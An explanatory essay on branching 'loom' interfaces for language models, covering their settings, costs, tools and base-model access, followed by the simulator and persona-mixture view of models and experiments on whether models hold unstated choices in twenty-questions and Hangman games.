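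Neither view shows exactly what the model receives. Loom sends only the last 6,000 characters of the path, roughly 1,500 tokens of English, while the reading view always displays the whole path. With nodes of 100 tokens, the root falls outside the prompt after about fifteen levels, and rewriting the opening of the story then has no effect on new continuations. Hoisting removes text from the map but not from the prompt. Loom also lets the user attach hidden memory to a node, so two paths with identical visible text may have had different prompts. The user should check the memory and length of each path before drawing conclusions from a difference between two branches.

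According to Reynolds and McDonell, a short prompt is enough for most stories. The text still in the context window usually implies enough about earlier events for the model to generate something consistent with them, and the user discards continuations that contradict the plot. This works well for writing a novel, but it means that the consistency of a long path partly reflects the user's choices.

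### Number of children, length and temperature

The main settings in a branching interface are the number of children per node, the length of each child, and the temperature. The number of children has the largest effect on how much text is generated because it multiplies at each level. Five children at each of four levels give 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 nodes. Five at the first level, three at the second, and two at the third and fourth give 5 + 15 + 30 + 60 = 110.

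If each node has 100 tokens, or about 75 words, the larger tree takes around four hours to read at 240 words a minute, and the smaller one takes 34 minutes. The difference in money is trivial by comparison. OpenAI's page for the base model *davinci-002* lists a price of 2 dollars per million tokens for both input and output. If the service charges for a 2,000-token prompt once per set of siblings, the larger tree costs about 87 cents and the smaller one about 25 cents. A user who generates five children at each level but extends only one of them has 20 nodes to read, which takes about six minutes.

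*The Compleat Cybornaut* describes how a group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, grew their trees in the spring of 2023. They generated 5 to 10 children near the root and fewer than 3 a few levels down. They wanted variety at the start, where a difference affects everything that follows, and speed and focus after that. If a promising branch got stuck in a boring passage, they raised the number of children or the temperature there to find a way out.

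This advice suits a writer who wants one good path. But two children show very little about what the model does at a deep node, since an outcome with a 20 percent probability is missing from both 64 percent of the time. With ten children, it is missing 11 percent of the time. A study of a late event in a text therefore needs most of its samples late in the tree, the reverse of the 2023 pattern.

The length of each continuation determines how often the user can intervene. Long continuations let a story develop in directions the user would not have thought of, but they take longer to read, and dialogues in particular can lose their format. Short ones give the user more control, because the user chooses more often and the model continues from each choice.

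Short continuations also make the model process more tokens, since every request sends the whole path again. For a 2,000-token prompt and a desired text of 1,000 tokens, a single request has 2,000 tokens of input. Ten requests for 100 tokens each have inputs of 2,000 tokens, then 2,100, and so on up to 2,900, for a total of 24,500. Services that store recently used prompts reduce this repeated processing, but the user still has to stop and choose just as often.

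The group's temperature range was 0.5 to just above 1. Users reported repetitive text at low settings and gibberish above 1.5. If three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and a node has ten children, the chance that at least one child begins with the least likely token is 65 percent. That chance falls to 20 percent at temperature 0.5 and rises to 88 percent at temperature 2. Only temperature 1 gives samples from the distribution the model computes, so it is the natural setting for studying a model. Other settings are for getting text one likes, or for quickly finding rare branches whose real frequency the user plans to measure afterwards.

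The right amount of variety also depends on the kind of text. *The Compleat Cybornaut* calls fiction "variance friendly" because an odd turn can pass for the author's intention and the story continues from it. There is much less room for variety in a scientific paper, because one false statement makes the text resemble a bad paper, and the model then tends to continue it as one. This suggests lower temperatures and shorter continuations for technical writing, with the user removing errors before the model builds on them.

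### Branching where the model is uncertain

Fixed settings start new branches at regular intervals, whether or not anything is undecided there. If the next token has a probability of 0.99, a second branch either repeats the first or begins with something incoherent. Reynolds and McDonell therefore proposed adaptive branching, which lets the next-token distribution decide how many branches to start:

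1. Compute the next-token distribution at the current position.
2. Draw a token, ignoring any that repeats an earlier draw.
3. Add its probability to a running total.
4. Draw again until the total passes a threshold.
5. Start one branch for each token drawn, and repeat the procedure at the next position of every branch.

If the threshold is 0.8 and the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, the total goes from 0.45 to 0.70 to 0.85, so the procedure starts three branches. If one token has a probability of 0.99, it normally starts one. The number can vary a little because the draws are random. In the first example, if a token with probability 0.01 is drawn first, the total after three draws is at most 0.71 and the procedure needs a fourth. Taking the tokens in order of probability avoids this variation.

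Suppose one token dominates at 17 positions of a 20-token passage and several tokens are plausible at the other 3. Adaptive branching, with three branches at each of those 3 positions, produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 leaves, while three branches at every position would produce about 3.5 billion. The tree also shows where the text could have gone differently, with long unbranched stretches between those points.

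A tree grown with a threshold of 0.8 can cover much less than 80 percent of what the model might write. Each of the 3 open positions keeps 0.85 of the probability and each of the 17 forced ones keeps 0.99, so after 20 tokens the tree covers 0.85³ × 0.99¹⁷, or about 52 percent. Nearly half of all runs would leave the tree, and that share grows with the length of the text. The 27 leaves also have unequal probabilities, so any count of them has to be weighted by probability.

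Adaptive branching finds places where the next token is uncertain, but the story may not be uncertain there. A new character's name gives many branches and perhaps no difference in plot. The procedure also needs the probabilities of the alternative tokens. The leading commercial models have stopped supplying these, so people now use it mainly with models on their own machines. Even an interface that returns five alternatives per position can't reach the threshold where fifty tokens are about equally likely.

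The generAItor interface of Spinner and colleagues instead selects branches by beam search. At every step, the program extends the sequences it has kept and then keeps the k most probable results, where k is the beam width. Branches with a low overall probability stop growing but stay visible. In the letter example, a beam width of 2 is enough to find " lawyer,", the more likely text that a program misses if it always takes the top token.

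The most probable text may be neither good nor typical. In Spinner and colleagues' demonstration, which uses the small model GPT-2 with a beam width of 3, the top branch after "The United States of America" is "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants". The second-best branch continues sensibly with immigrants "from all over the globe", and the user selects that one. A beam-search tree like this shows which sequences the model ranks highest, whereas Loom's tree, at temperature 1, shows a sample of what the model writes. The two can look alike on the screen, and a reader who mistakes a beam-search tree for a sample may conclude that a model usually repeats itself when it does so only under beam search.

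### Bringing branches back together

Branches in a tree never rejoin, but writers of interactive stories usually want some of them to. Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 interface allowed a node to have several parents, and allowed cycles for plots about time travel. In Loom, according to its glossary, a node can have only one parent. This makes generating text simpler, because a node with two parents has two possible prompts.

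Summers-Stay and Voss (2024), in *Generating Converging Narratives for Games with Large Language Models*, tried using both prompts at once. At each step, their program computes a next-token distribution for each storyline, combines them, and appends the highest-scoring token to both storylines. They compared five ways of combining the distributions, including taking the larger of the two probabilities, the smaller, or the average. If the smaller is used, a token with probability 0.05 in one storyline and 0.04 in the other scores 0.04, so only tokens that fit both storylines can score well. They used a 13-billion-parameter model called MythoMax because the other models they tried did poorly on short prompts at temperature 0.

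When one prompt asked for a list of Japanese companies and another for a list of car companies, the smaller-probability method produced Toyota, Honda, Nissan and other Japanese carmakers, plus the Korean firms Kia and Hyundai. When the prompts asked for descriptions of a new racecar and a ragged old sweater, the text described the sweater before moving on to a modern sports car. Summers-Stay and Voss found that the method of combining mattered less than they had expected. They judged the results themselves, without fixed criteria, so their examples show that the technique can work but not how often it does. The text after the join is not a sample from the model's distribution for either storyline, so it should be excluded from any count of the model's behavior.

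### Programs in use in 2026

The Loom-like programs of 2023 have not converged on one public successor, though *The Compleat Cybornaut* expected them to. The original Loom still runs, and several smaller programs, including Tapestry Loom, are built on the same idea.

The best-documented successor is a plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking program. When the user presses Control-Space in a note, the plugin generates several continuations of the text up to the cursor. It shows the tree in a sidebar and can use models from Cohere, TextSynth, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service. Obsidian Stats, which tracks such plugins, counted 5,970 downloads after 852 days, with no new release in the last 166. That is a small number for an idea that people discuss so often, and not everyone who downloaded the plugin still uses it.

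Another program, for base models only, runs in a web browser and saves the tree there every second. Its instructions still tell users to download their trees, which is a good precaution with any of these tools because samples are irreplaceable once the model that produced them is no longer available. The original Loom saves its trees as JSON files, a plain text format that other programs can read.

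Newer tools mostly branch conversations rather than documents. *Loom: LLM Interface*, a separate application despite its name, connects to Anthropic's models and to nearly 300 models through OpenRouter. Users can request several replies to the same message, compare them and continue from any of them. Hamza's *Graph Chat* presents an Obsidian plugin that splits a chat into diverging threads and saves each chat as a linked note. *Branching Text Generation in Obsidian* describes another plugin, archnet, which uses Obsidian's Canvas, a surface for arranging cards and arrows. The user selects a card, and the generated texts become new cards. Its developer objects to chat windows because the branch a user doesn't take disappears, though it may be more interesting than the one the user kept.

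The large chat products have adopted a limited form of branching. ChatGPT keeps the earlier version when a user edits a message, and in September 2025 OpenAI added a command that starts a new chat from a chosen point in an old one. These features help people recover a conversation that went wrong, but they show only one branch at a time, so they are of little use for reading ten replies side by side.

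### Which base models researchers can still reach

The people who developed these methods relied on base models, and access to the best-known ones depended on OpenAI. The AI Safety Camp group used code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's Codex series for programming, which was free during its test period. In March 2023 OpenAI emailed its customers that it would end the Codex service, including code-davinci-002, on 23 March, and recommended GPT-3.5-Turbo, a tuned model, as the replacement. A customer posted the email in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*.

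The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that users had only a few days' notice and that OpenAI, after complaints, promised to keep the model available to researchers. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticizes that promise because researchers had to fill in a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access was for a limited, unspecified period. The article mainly argues that if a result changes with a newer model, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the first experiment was wrong. Similarly, a tree grown from code-davinci-002 remains readable, but without access to the model nobody can add a node to it or check how typical its branches were.

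OpenAI's public substitute was davinci-002, which the company describes as a replacement for the GPT-3 base models and not trained to follow instructions. In 2023 OpenAI also offered the base version of GPT-4 to a limited number of researchers studying alignment or the risks of AI. davinci-002 has since been scheduled for retirement. Microsoft's *legacy models* page lists it with a date of 27 January 2025. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* gives 28 September 2026 as the date when OpenAI's own service drops davinci-002 and the smaller babbage-002, and names gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini, both tuned models, as replacements. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* also covers versions of davinci-002 and babbage-002 that customers trained further. If OpenAI kept to that date, it no longer sells public access to any base model that can be used for growing trees.

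Open models are now the dependable choice because a downloaded copy can't be withdrawn. Developers including Meta, Google and Alibaba have released the weights of base models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The Llama 3 in socketteer's instructions is a compressed version that a laptop can run. The compression rounds the model's weights to about four bits each, which slightly changes its probabilities, so an experiment should use the same file throughout. Open models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. To use the base version of a leading commercial model, a researcher has to work at the company that trained it or be given access by that company.

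### Branching on a chat model

The only strong models most people can use are tuned chat models, but a tree can still teach them something about these models. If eight replies to one question include six answers and two refusals, the user learns that the model doesn't always treat the question the same way, which a single reply wouldn't show. Changing one word of the question and generating eight more replies shows whether the wording matters, at least if the effect is large. Branching late in a conversation and again near its beginning can show how much the model's behaviour depends on the earlier conversation.

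The comparison must account for several things that a base model doesn't have. A chat product normally adds its own instructions before the user's first message. Most chat services accept only complete messages, so a user can branch between replies but loses Loom's most useful operation, branching in the middle of one. With a reasoning model, two sibling replies may differ because of unrecorded chains of thought.

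Chat models also tend to give less varied replies. *The Compleat Cybornaut* advises a temperature of about 1.2 to 1.3 for the chat version of GPT-4, because its outputs were nearly identical at lower settings and incoherent at higher ones. The group itself dealt with this by using both types of model, generating many branches with code-davinci-002 and developing the promising ones with GPT-4. The guide acknowledges that comparing these two models is not a fair test of base against tuned models, since they also differ in ability and training data. Combining them is a sensible way to work, but the final text then reflects the tuned model's habits, so the tree should record which model wrote each node.

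### How people have got on with tree interfaces

Reynolds and McDonell's five testers in 2021 were enthusiastic. Together they wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with GPT-3, and three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before. But the interface made text easier to generate than to change, and Reynolds and McDonell found that this encouraged passive use. People picked from what the model offered and accepted the shape of the resulting tree. This was fun, rather like a text adventure, but it could damage their feeling that the work was theirs.

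Reynolds and McDonell responded with features that made it easier to contribute, such as simpler editing and a place outside the tree for notes, which users had been keeping in a separate text file. Passive use is less of a problem for studying a model and may even help, because the model then generates all the text after the prompt, though the user still influences the result by choosing among continuations.

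Spinner and colleagues tested generAItor on two groups. One group was six people without a background in computational linguistics, who each wrote a short article about the United States with GPT-2 in a session of 15 to 25 minutes, with a researcher beside them. All six found the program easy to use. The tree helped them notice repetitions and drop them quickly, and the alternative paths gave them ideas. They complained about the manual work, and some suggested nodes containing whole sentences instead of single tokens. One felt the model was "working against him". GPT-2 is weak by current standards, so some of the frustration may have come from the model rather than the tree.

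Four computational linguists used the program to examine how the small model RedPajama Instruct handles negation and whether a related base model shows social biases. All of them could work independently after a minute or two. Two came up with new prompts and ideas, while the other two needed more guidance. One linguist objected that when the distribution is flat, the few branches on the screen are misleading because many others with nearly the same probability are missing. This objection applies to every tree of top-ranked tokens. The RedPajama models also sometimes produced only spaces and line breaks, which made the tree useless for those prompts.

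The same paper gives an example of what an expert can find with such a tool. For "After receiving their degree, John wants to become", GPT-2's top continuation was a lawyer, and for Jessica it was a nurse. Both continuations went on to include doubts about the plan, which a test of only the next word would have missed. This led the expert to try prompts about why each had not become a doctor. In GPT-2's continuations, John was "a man of God", while Jessica "was afraid of the consequences of her actions". The expert compared the most probable sequences for a few names, with random sampling switched off, so these differences are ideas to test and not yet measurements of bias. Spinner and colleagues seem to agree, since they left linguistic statistics off the branches so that users would not generalize from a few local observations. One participant asked for statistical tests to follow up on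 patterns seen in the tree.

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) branch on decisions instead of tokens. They object that the differences between answers sampled from a model don't reveal what each answer assumes. In their system, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a tree of decisions about an open question. For "Should we fear death?", an early decision might be whether to ask what death takes from a person or to start from the experience of facing it. Each option leads to further decisions and finally to an answer. A second agent checks the tree, for instance by trying to think of a reasonable option that is missing, and a third repairs what fails. The trees for philosophical questions had 60 decisions and 140 answers on average, and those for poems had 464 and 632.

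Fifteen students took part, five each in philosophy, poetry and the judging of AI behaviour. The philosophy students developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored the tree for up to twenty minutes and revised it. One reversed the answer, one restructured the essay, two changed a definition or a conclusion, and one added open questions. The students judging AI behaviour first ranked four sample replies to a difficult request. After using the tree, two changed their ideal reply and three kept theirs but added to it. Several participants valued seeing where two answers diverged.

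Every participant used the tree second, so some of the revisions may come from having more time to think. Ye and colleagues claim only that people who had done as much as they wanted with the ordinary tool could still develop their ideas further. None of the participants used a tree of sampled continuations, so the study doesn't show whether branching on decisions works better than Loom's method. The two methods also aren't interchangeable for studying a model. The agents were told to include every defensible option, so an answer can appear in their tree even if the model would never give it to someone who just asked the question.

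Some participants also struggled with the size of the structure. One called it overwhelming, though useful. Another, who reversed the essay's answer, preferred ChatGPT for following a single line of thought and worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure". Something similar had happened to the first users of Loom.

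## From many continuations to possible worlds and characters

A user who reads twenty sibling continuations soon notices that they differ in more than wording. Suppose the prompt opens a story in which a doctor visits an old patient at night, washes her hands twice and sends the nurse out of the room. The patient recovers in one continuation and dies before morning in another, so the two describe different futures. The continuations also differ on what is already true as the doctor stands at the bedside. In some she has come to help him and in others to poison him, and the prompt is consistent with both.

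Reynolds and McDonell named the two kinds of disagreement. Dynamic multiplicity is the range of futures that can follow from a single present. Interpretational multiplicity is the range of presents that fit the same words. Their example is a story's mysterious mentor, who may be good or evil. The reader doesn't know which, the hero may not know either, and the hero's doubts affect what happens next. No description in ordinary language fixes everything that could matter later, so a language model's continuations contain both kinds of disagreement at once. For example, the room with the patient in it may have a desk that the prompt never mentions, and a later event may depend on a forged will inside it.

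A hidden variable is a fact that the prompt leaves open and that later text may settle. To find out whether continuations disagree because of a hidden variable, the user can add a sentence that settles the fact and generate again. After "She had brought the poison in her bag", the continuations should agree about why she came but still differ about whether the patient drinks it. The line between hidden variables and future events is not always sharp. If a continuation has the doctor decide on murder only when she sees the patient's face, she becomes guilty during the continuation and was not already guilty when the prompt ended.

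### The many-worlds analogy

Reynolds and McDonell compared the tree of continuations with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett. Quantum theory gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement. On the more familiar account only one result happens, but on Everett's they all do, each in its own branch, and the branches soon lose all contact with one another. A language model likewise gives probabilities to an enormous number of continuations of one text, none of which is the "real" one. Reynolds and McDonell also borrowed an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who imagined a machine that could simulate every physically possible environment. They called language models a first approximation to this machine, while granting that the models fall well short of it.

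The analogy usefully reminds the user that the continuation on the screen has no special status among the alternatives, but it breaks down in at least three places. First, quantum branches have amplitudes, which can cancel each other out, so that two routes to a result can make it less likely than one route alone, whereas a language model's probabilities only add up. If two separate sets of continuations lead to the doctor's arrest, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the arrest has a probability of at least 0.05. Second, every branch in Everett's theory exists, but a continuation exists only once the sampler has drawn it. Third, a Loom user can read the branches side by side and paste a paragraph from one into another, but observers in Everett's theory have no access to other branches.

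Weather forecasting is a simpler comparison for a tree of continuations, and both can be understood without quantum mechanics. Forecasters don't know the exact present state of the atmosphere, so they run their model many times from slightly different starting points and count how many runs predict rain. The spread of the runs combines uncertainty about the present with uncertainty about what follows from it.

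### What a clue does to the tree

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user samples 1,000 continuations of the doctor story at temperature 1. She proves harmless in 650 of them (65 percent) and guilty in 350 (35 percent). Real continuations often end before the matter is settled and need a third count, which this example leaves out. Now take a clue, the sentence "She turned the label of the bottle to the wall." It comes directly after the prompt with probability 0.1 in the stories where she is harmless and 0.5 in those where she is guilty. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her probability of guilt after the clue:

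P(guilty | clue) = (0.35 × 0.5) / (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.1) = 0.175 / 0.24 ≈ 0.73

The user adds the clue to the prompt, generates again, and finds a guilty doctor in about 73 percent of the new continuations. If the figures 0.1 and 0.5 came from the same tree, they had to agree with this result, apart from sampling error. Of the 1,000 continuations, 175 contain the clue and a guilty doctor, and 65 contain the clue and a harmless one. 175 out of 240 is 73 percent. The chain rule guarantees this agreement for any program that writes one token at a time, even one whose stories make no sense, so it doesn't show that the model weighs evidence as a detective would.

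The comparison becomes a test if the likelihoods come from other prompts, because the chain rule then doesn't guarantee that the results will agree. The user writes two new versions of the opening, one stating at the start that the doctor has come to poison the patient and one stating that she has come to help. A token-probability display that covers the prompt shows the clue's probability after each version without any sampling. Suppose these probabilities are again 0.5 and 0.1. Combined with the 35 percent from the original prompt, they predict that the clue should have a probability of 0.24 after the original prompt, and that about 73 percent of the continuations after the clue should have a guilty doctor.

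If both predictions hold, the model treats the open prompt as a mixture of the two settled ones, at least for this clue. With 100 new continuations, a true rate of 73 percent would usually give a count between 64 and 82. A count of 40 would contradict the mixture picture, but the prompt's wording could be the reason. A story that names the poisoner in its first line is a different kind of story from a whodunnit, and writers place clues in it differently. To test for this, the user can state the character's guilt in several ways, such as in the narrator's voice, in a diary entry and in a summary on the book's cover, and check whether the result holds.

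### From worlds to speakers

The most important hidden variable is often the speaker's identity. The sentence "I have worked here for eleven years and I have never seen anything like it" could come from a nurse, a zookeeper or a prison guard, and samples from a base model will include several such speakers. Once a continuation mentions a hospital ward, the rest of that branch tends to stay with the nurse, while sibling branches continue with other speakers. A user who explores the tree for plots therefore also finds a range of characters that the prompt didn't name.

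Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this into a formula. For a limited number of possible speakers z, it reads:

P(text | prompt) = Σ_z P(z | prompt) × P(text | prompt, z)

A speaker here includes a state of mind, with particular beliefs, emotions and goals. Generating a text this way would mean drawing a speaker who fits the prompt, then drawing what that speaker would write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.5 for the nurse, 0.3 for the zookeeper and 0.2 for the guard, and that the next sentence mentions a patient with probability 0.4 if the nurse is speaking, 0.01 if the zookeeper is and 0.02 if the guard is. The overall probability of such a sentence is 0.2 + 0.003 + 0.004 = 0.207. After that sentence, the probability that the nurse is speaking is 0.2 / 0.207, or 97 percent. One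 sentence can almost settle who is speaking, which helps explain why characters in a tree seem to appear suddenly.

The formula holds for the training text by construction, since somebody wrote each document in some state of mind. A base model estimates how that text would continue, so its probabilities should come close to the same mixture. Kang and colleagues therefore call base models "persona mixture models". But a model could match the mixture without any part of its network representing a speaker, just as a table of word frequencies can reflect the habits of many writers without listing them. Separate evidence is needed to show whether networks represent speakers.

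A prompt that describes someone as a 40-year-old teacher from Ohio fits many people, so two continuations may give the teacher incompatible families, politics and tempers. Kang and colleagues argue that the experimenter has then split one population into two, and that the model has made no error. To continue with one of these teachers, the user has to keep the new facts from that continuation in the prompt. Earlier researchers kept a character consistent by opening the prompt with a long life story, and Kang and colleagues found that short samples of a person's dialogue also work.

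*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour. The paper treats the claim that models learn to simulate such personas as a hypothesis. A single continuation is rarely long enough to show a persona in this sense, since it shows one person in one situation.

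### How "simulator" became the word

The best-known statement of this view is the online essay "Simulators" (2022) by janus, who had used GPT-3 extensively before writing it. According to janus, the name was never a deliberate choice. It came after hours of generating text, when it seemed obvious that doing so meant running simulations. The essay gives reasons for preferring the word, but janus presents them as rationalizations after the fact, because the experience itself was hard to convey.

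Researchers at the time mostly tested GPT-3 on short questions with known answers, which made it look like a machine for answering questions. But janus had mostly used it for open-ended texts that ran to hundreds of pages and stayed consistent from page to page. Someone who uses a model this way sees situations develop and characters make plans, misunderstand each other and change their minds.

The essay's central distinction is between the simulator, the model itself, and the simulacra, the things it simulates, including characters. The model is a rule for how a text continues, much as the laws of physics are a rule for how one state of the world leads to the next. We attribute a failed exam to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer in a generated dialogue belongs to one character under one prompt, and the same model may answer correctly under another. Goals also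 belong to characters. A model can write a smuggler and the customs officer who catches him in the same scene without having a goal of its own that favours either.

This testimony is good evidence of how the idea arose but much weaker evidence that it is right, since characters in a long text stay consistent partly because of which branches the user chose. The essay acknowledges a difference between a language model and a physics simulation. A few pages of text leave most of the real situation unspecified, so the simulation has no complete underlying state, and the model fills in details only when the text requires them.

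### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) made the argument that has done most to spread this picture among researchers, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They imagined a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot has to think of an object without naming it, and a person tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object at the start. The chatbot, they argued, produces each answer on the spot to fit its earlier answers. At any moment, a set of objects fits all the answers so far, and each new answer shrinks that set.

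The regenerate button can test whether a chatbot playing twenty questions has settled on an object. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. By analogy, Shanahan and colleagues argued, a chatbot doesn't commit to one character either. The conversation so far fits a range of characters, and each further line narrows the range. They call this range a superposition, which they define simply as a distribution. They compared the chatbot to an actor who is improvising rather than one who has studied a part.

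They made two qualifications that later retellings often omit. They took no position on whether anything inside the network represents the characters, and they acknowledged in a footnote that a chatbot could easily commit to an object, for instance by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user.

*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game for students who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. It compares the game to the "surprise version" of twenty questions, which the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In that version, the other players agree not to choose an object, and each must only make sure that some object still fits all the answers given. The guesser arrives at an object that nobody had chosen, and different questions would have led to a different one.

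### Does the model hold a choice it has not stated?

Several groups have since played such games with real models, and some initially interpreted the results differently. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told each model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects. After each question and answer, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked there which item the model had chosen, leaving the main game undisturbed. GPT-4o's answer changed in about 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with objects, even at temperature 0. Most models changed their answer at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

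Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that there was no goal to drift. Every run has the same text through the instruction to choose secretly and the reply "DONE". The model's internal state depends only on the text so far, so it is also the same in every run. If the model later names different numbers in different runs, the difference must have arisen afterwards, when the sampler drew the number.

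Shkolnikov tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only told them to choose, their later answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt included "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that choice about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. When the sampler picked an option and the experimenter kept it in the text, the models followed it in about 99 percent of branches. The drift that Luo and colleagues had measured appeared when the text contained no choice and nearly disappeared when it did.

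Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a different check on 17 models. They wrote into the conversation that the model had thought of a number from 1 to 10. Then, in separate trials, they asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and the same for each number up to 10, 200 times each. A player who has chosen a number says yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. Seven of the models never said yes, so their sum was 0. The sum was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B.

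These results also count against the simplest form of the superposition picture, although Huang and colleagues were not testing it. If a model's answers reflected a distribution over ten possible numbers, it would say yes to each number as often as that number was the secret one, and the rates would again add up to 1. A sum of 0 therefore fits neither a fixed choice nor a well-calibrated mixture. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judge each guess separately and answer no because a guess is usually wrong. A sum near 1 does not prove much either. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085 with ten numbers, more than half of which came from saying yes to 7, but it reached 2.18 with three numbers and 0 with thirty. The chat models in this test clearly did not simulate a careful player, but the test leaves open how well a base model would do.

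Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o up to 250 comparison questions about one unnamed object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o first contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5 percent of games without a contradiction. They attribute the contradictions to GPT-4o having no hidden object in mind. But it still finished only 21 percent of games without a contradiction when they told it the object at every step, and 27.5 percent when they also gave it a full ranking of the objects, so most of the contradictions must have had some other cause.

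In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the workaround that Shanahan and colleagues had put in their footnote. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers split the game into branches. In one branch they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked whether its word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A consistent player confirms only its own word. Models that saw only the public conversation did this in 2 to 12 percent of games, while models that could also see all their earlier hidden reasoning did so in 82 to 98 percent. A short private note that the program updated each turn worked about as well, with 76 to 100 percent for the best design.

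Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no chatbot limited to the public conversation can succeed. Suppose two words both fit the letters so far, and the next guess is a letter that only one of them contains. The conversation is the same whichever word is secret, so the chatbot's reply has the same probabilities in both cases, but the rules require different replies. The proof depends on the secret varying between games that look the same. A chatbot that always picked "jazz" could play without contradicting itself or giving the word away. So the twenty-questions argument holds for choices that vary from run to run in systems whose only memory is the visible text, but not for systems that keep private notes. In late 2026, it matters a good deal which kind of system a user is talking to.

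### Chess engines and predictors

One reader of the multiverse account objected that many programs branch. The chess engine Stockfish could also assign probabilities to moves, producing a huge tree of possible games, and nobody finds that profound. Perhaps language models seem to contain worlds only because people are so good at reading worlds into text.

One difference is that a chess position is completely visible. The branches of a chess tree differ only about the future, never about the present, so chess has only dynamic multiplicity. Poker is closer, because a poker program has to keep track of which cards an opponent might hold, and every bet changes those probabilities. A language model's tree is therefore interesting for its hidden facts and for how consistently later text respects them once they come out, rather than for its branching. A program that chose each word by looking only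 at the previous three would also produce a branching tree, and a generous reader might find a guilty doctor in it, but a page later the program would have no record of her guilt.

But the objection applies to anyone who judges by reading alone, because twenty continuations cannot show whether the program tracks the hidden fact or the reader supplies it. The doctor test with separate prompts is one way to find out, and looking inside the network is another.

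Other critics accept the facts about how the model works but object to the word "simulator". They argue that it adds little to the statement that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data, and that it distracts from what that data contains. Defenders reply that the word makes it clear that the data come from a vast number of writers, so one should expect different behaviour whenever the context suggests a different writer. They also think it helps people avoid the mistakes of treating a base model as a single agent with goals or as a device that merely recombines phrases.

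Describing a language model as a simulator and describing it as a predictor allow the same probabilities, so no set of samples can decide between the two descriptions. If a doctor is guilty of poisoning in 35 percent of continuations, that percentage reflects how stories with this opening continue, not how often real doctors poison people, which is very rare. People who think of the model as a simulator of the world can easily forget this, so "predictor" is the safer word. But "predictor" also suggests a machine that gives one best guess, whereas the tree shows many possible continuations.

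### Hidden states inside networks

Some of the clearest evidence that networks keep track of hidden facts comes from artificial languages, where researchers know the hidden facts exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One of their examples cycles through three states. The first always emits 0, the second always emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 at random. A reader who sees only the output must work out which state the machine is in. The reader's probabilities for the states are called the belief state, and each new symbol updates them by Bayes' rule.

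At the start, the reader gives each of the three states a probability of one third. If the first symbols are 0 and 1, the reader can be certain that the random symbol comes next, since no other position in the cycle allows 0 followed by 1. If they are 1 and 0, the machine is equally likely to be about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In all three situations, the next symbol is 0 with a probability of exactly one half. The symbol after that differs:

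| What the reader has seen | Next symbol is 0 | Symbol after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 25% |

A token-probability display would look the same in all three cases, although the reader knows quite different things in each. Two-symbol continuations would reveal the difference, which is the clearest reason to use a tree as well as a display when a hidden variable matters.

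Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the output of such machines. The networks saw only symbols and were trained only to predict the next one. The researchers then looked for a linear formula that would turn a network's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) into the correct belief state. For one machine, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern when plotted in a triangle, and the same pattern appeared in the activations. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern vanished, so the method alone had not produced it.

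For another machine, many different belief states give the same next-symbol probabilities, but the network still represented these states differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, and distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. Although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol, it had to keep the states distinct to predict later ones.

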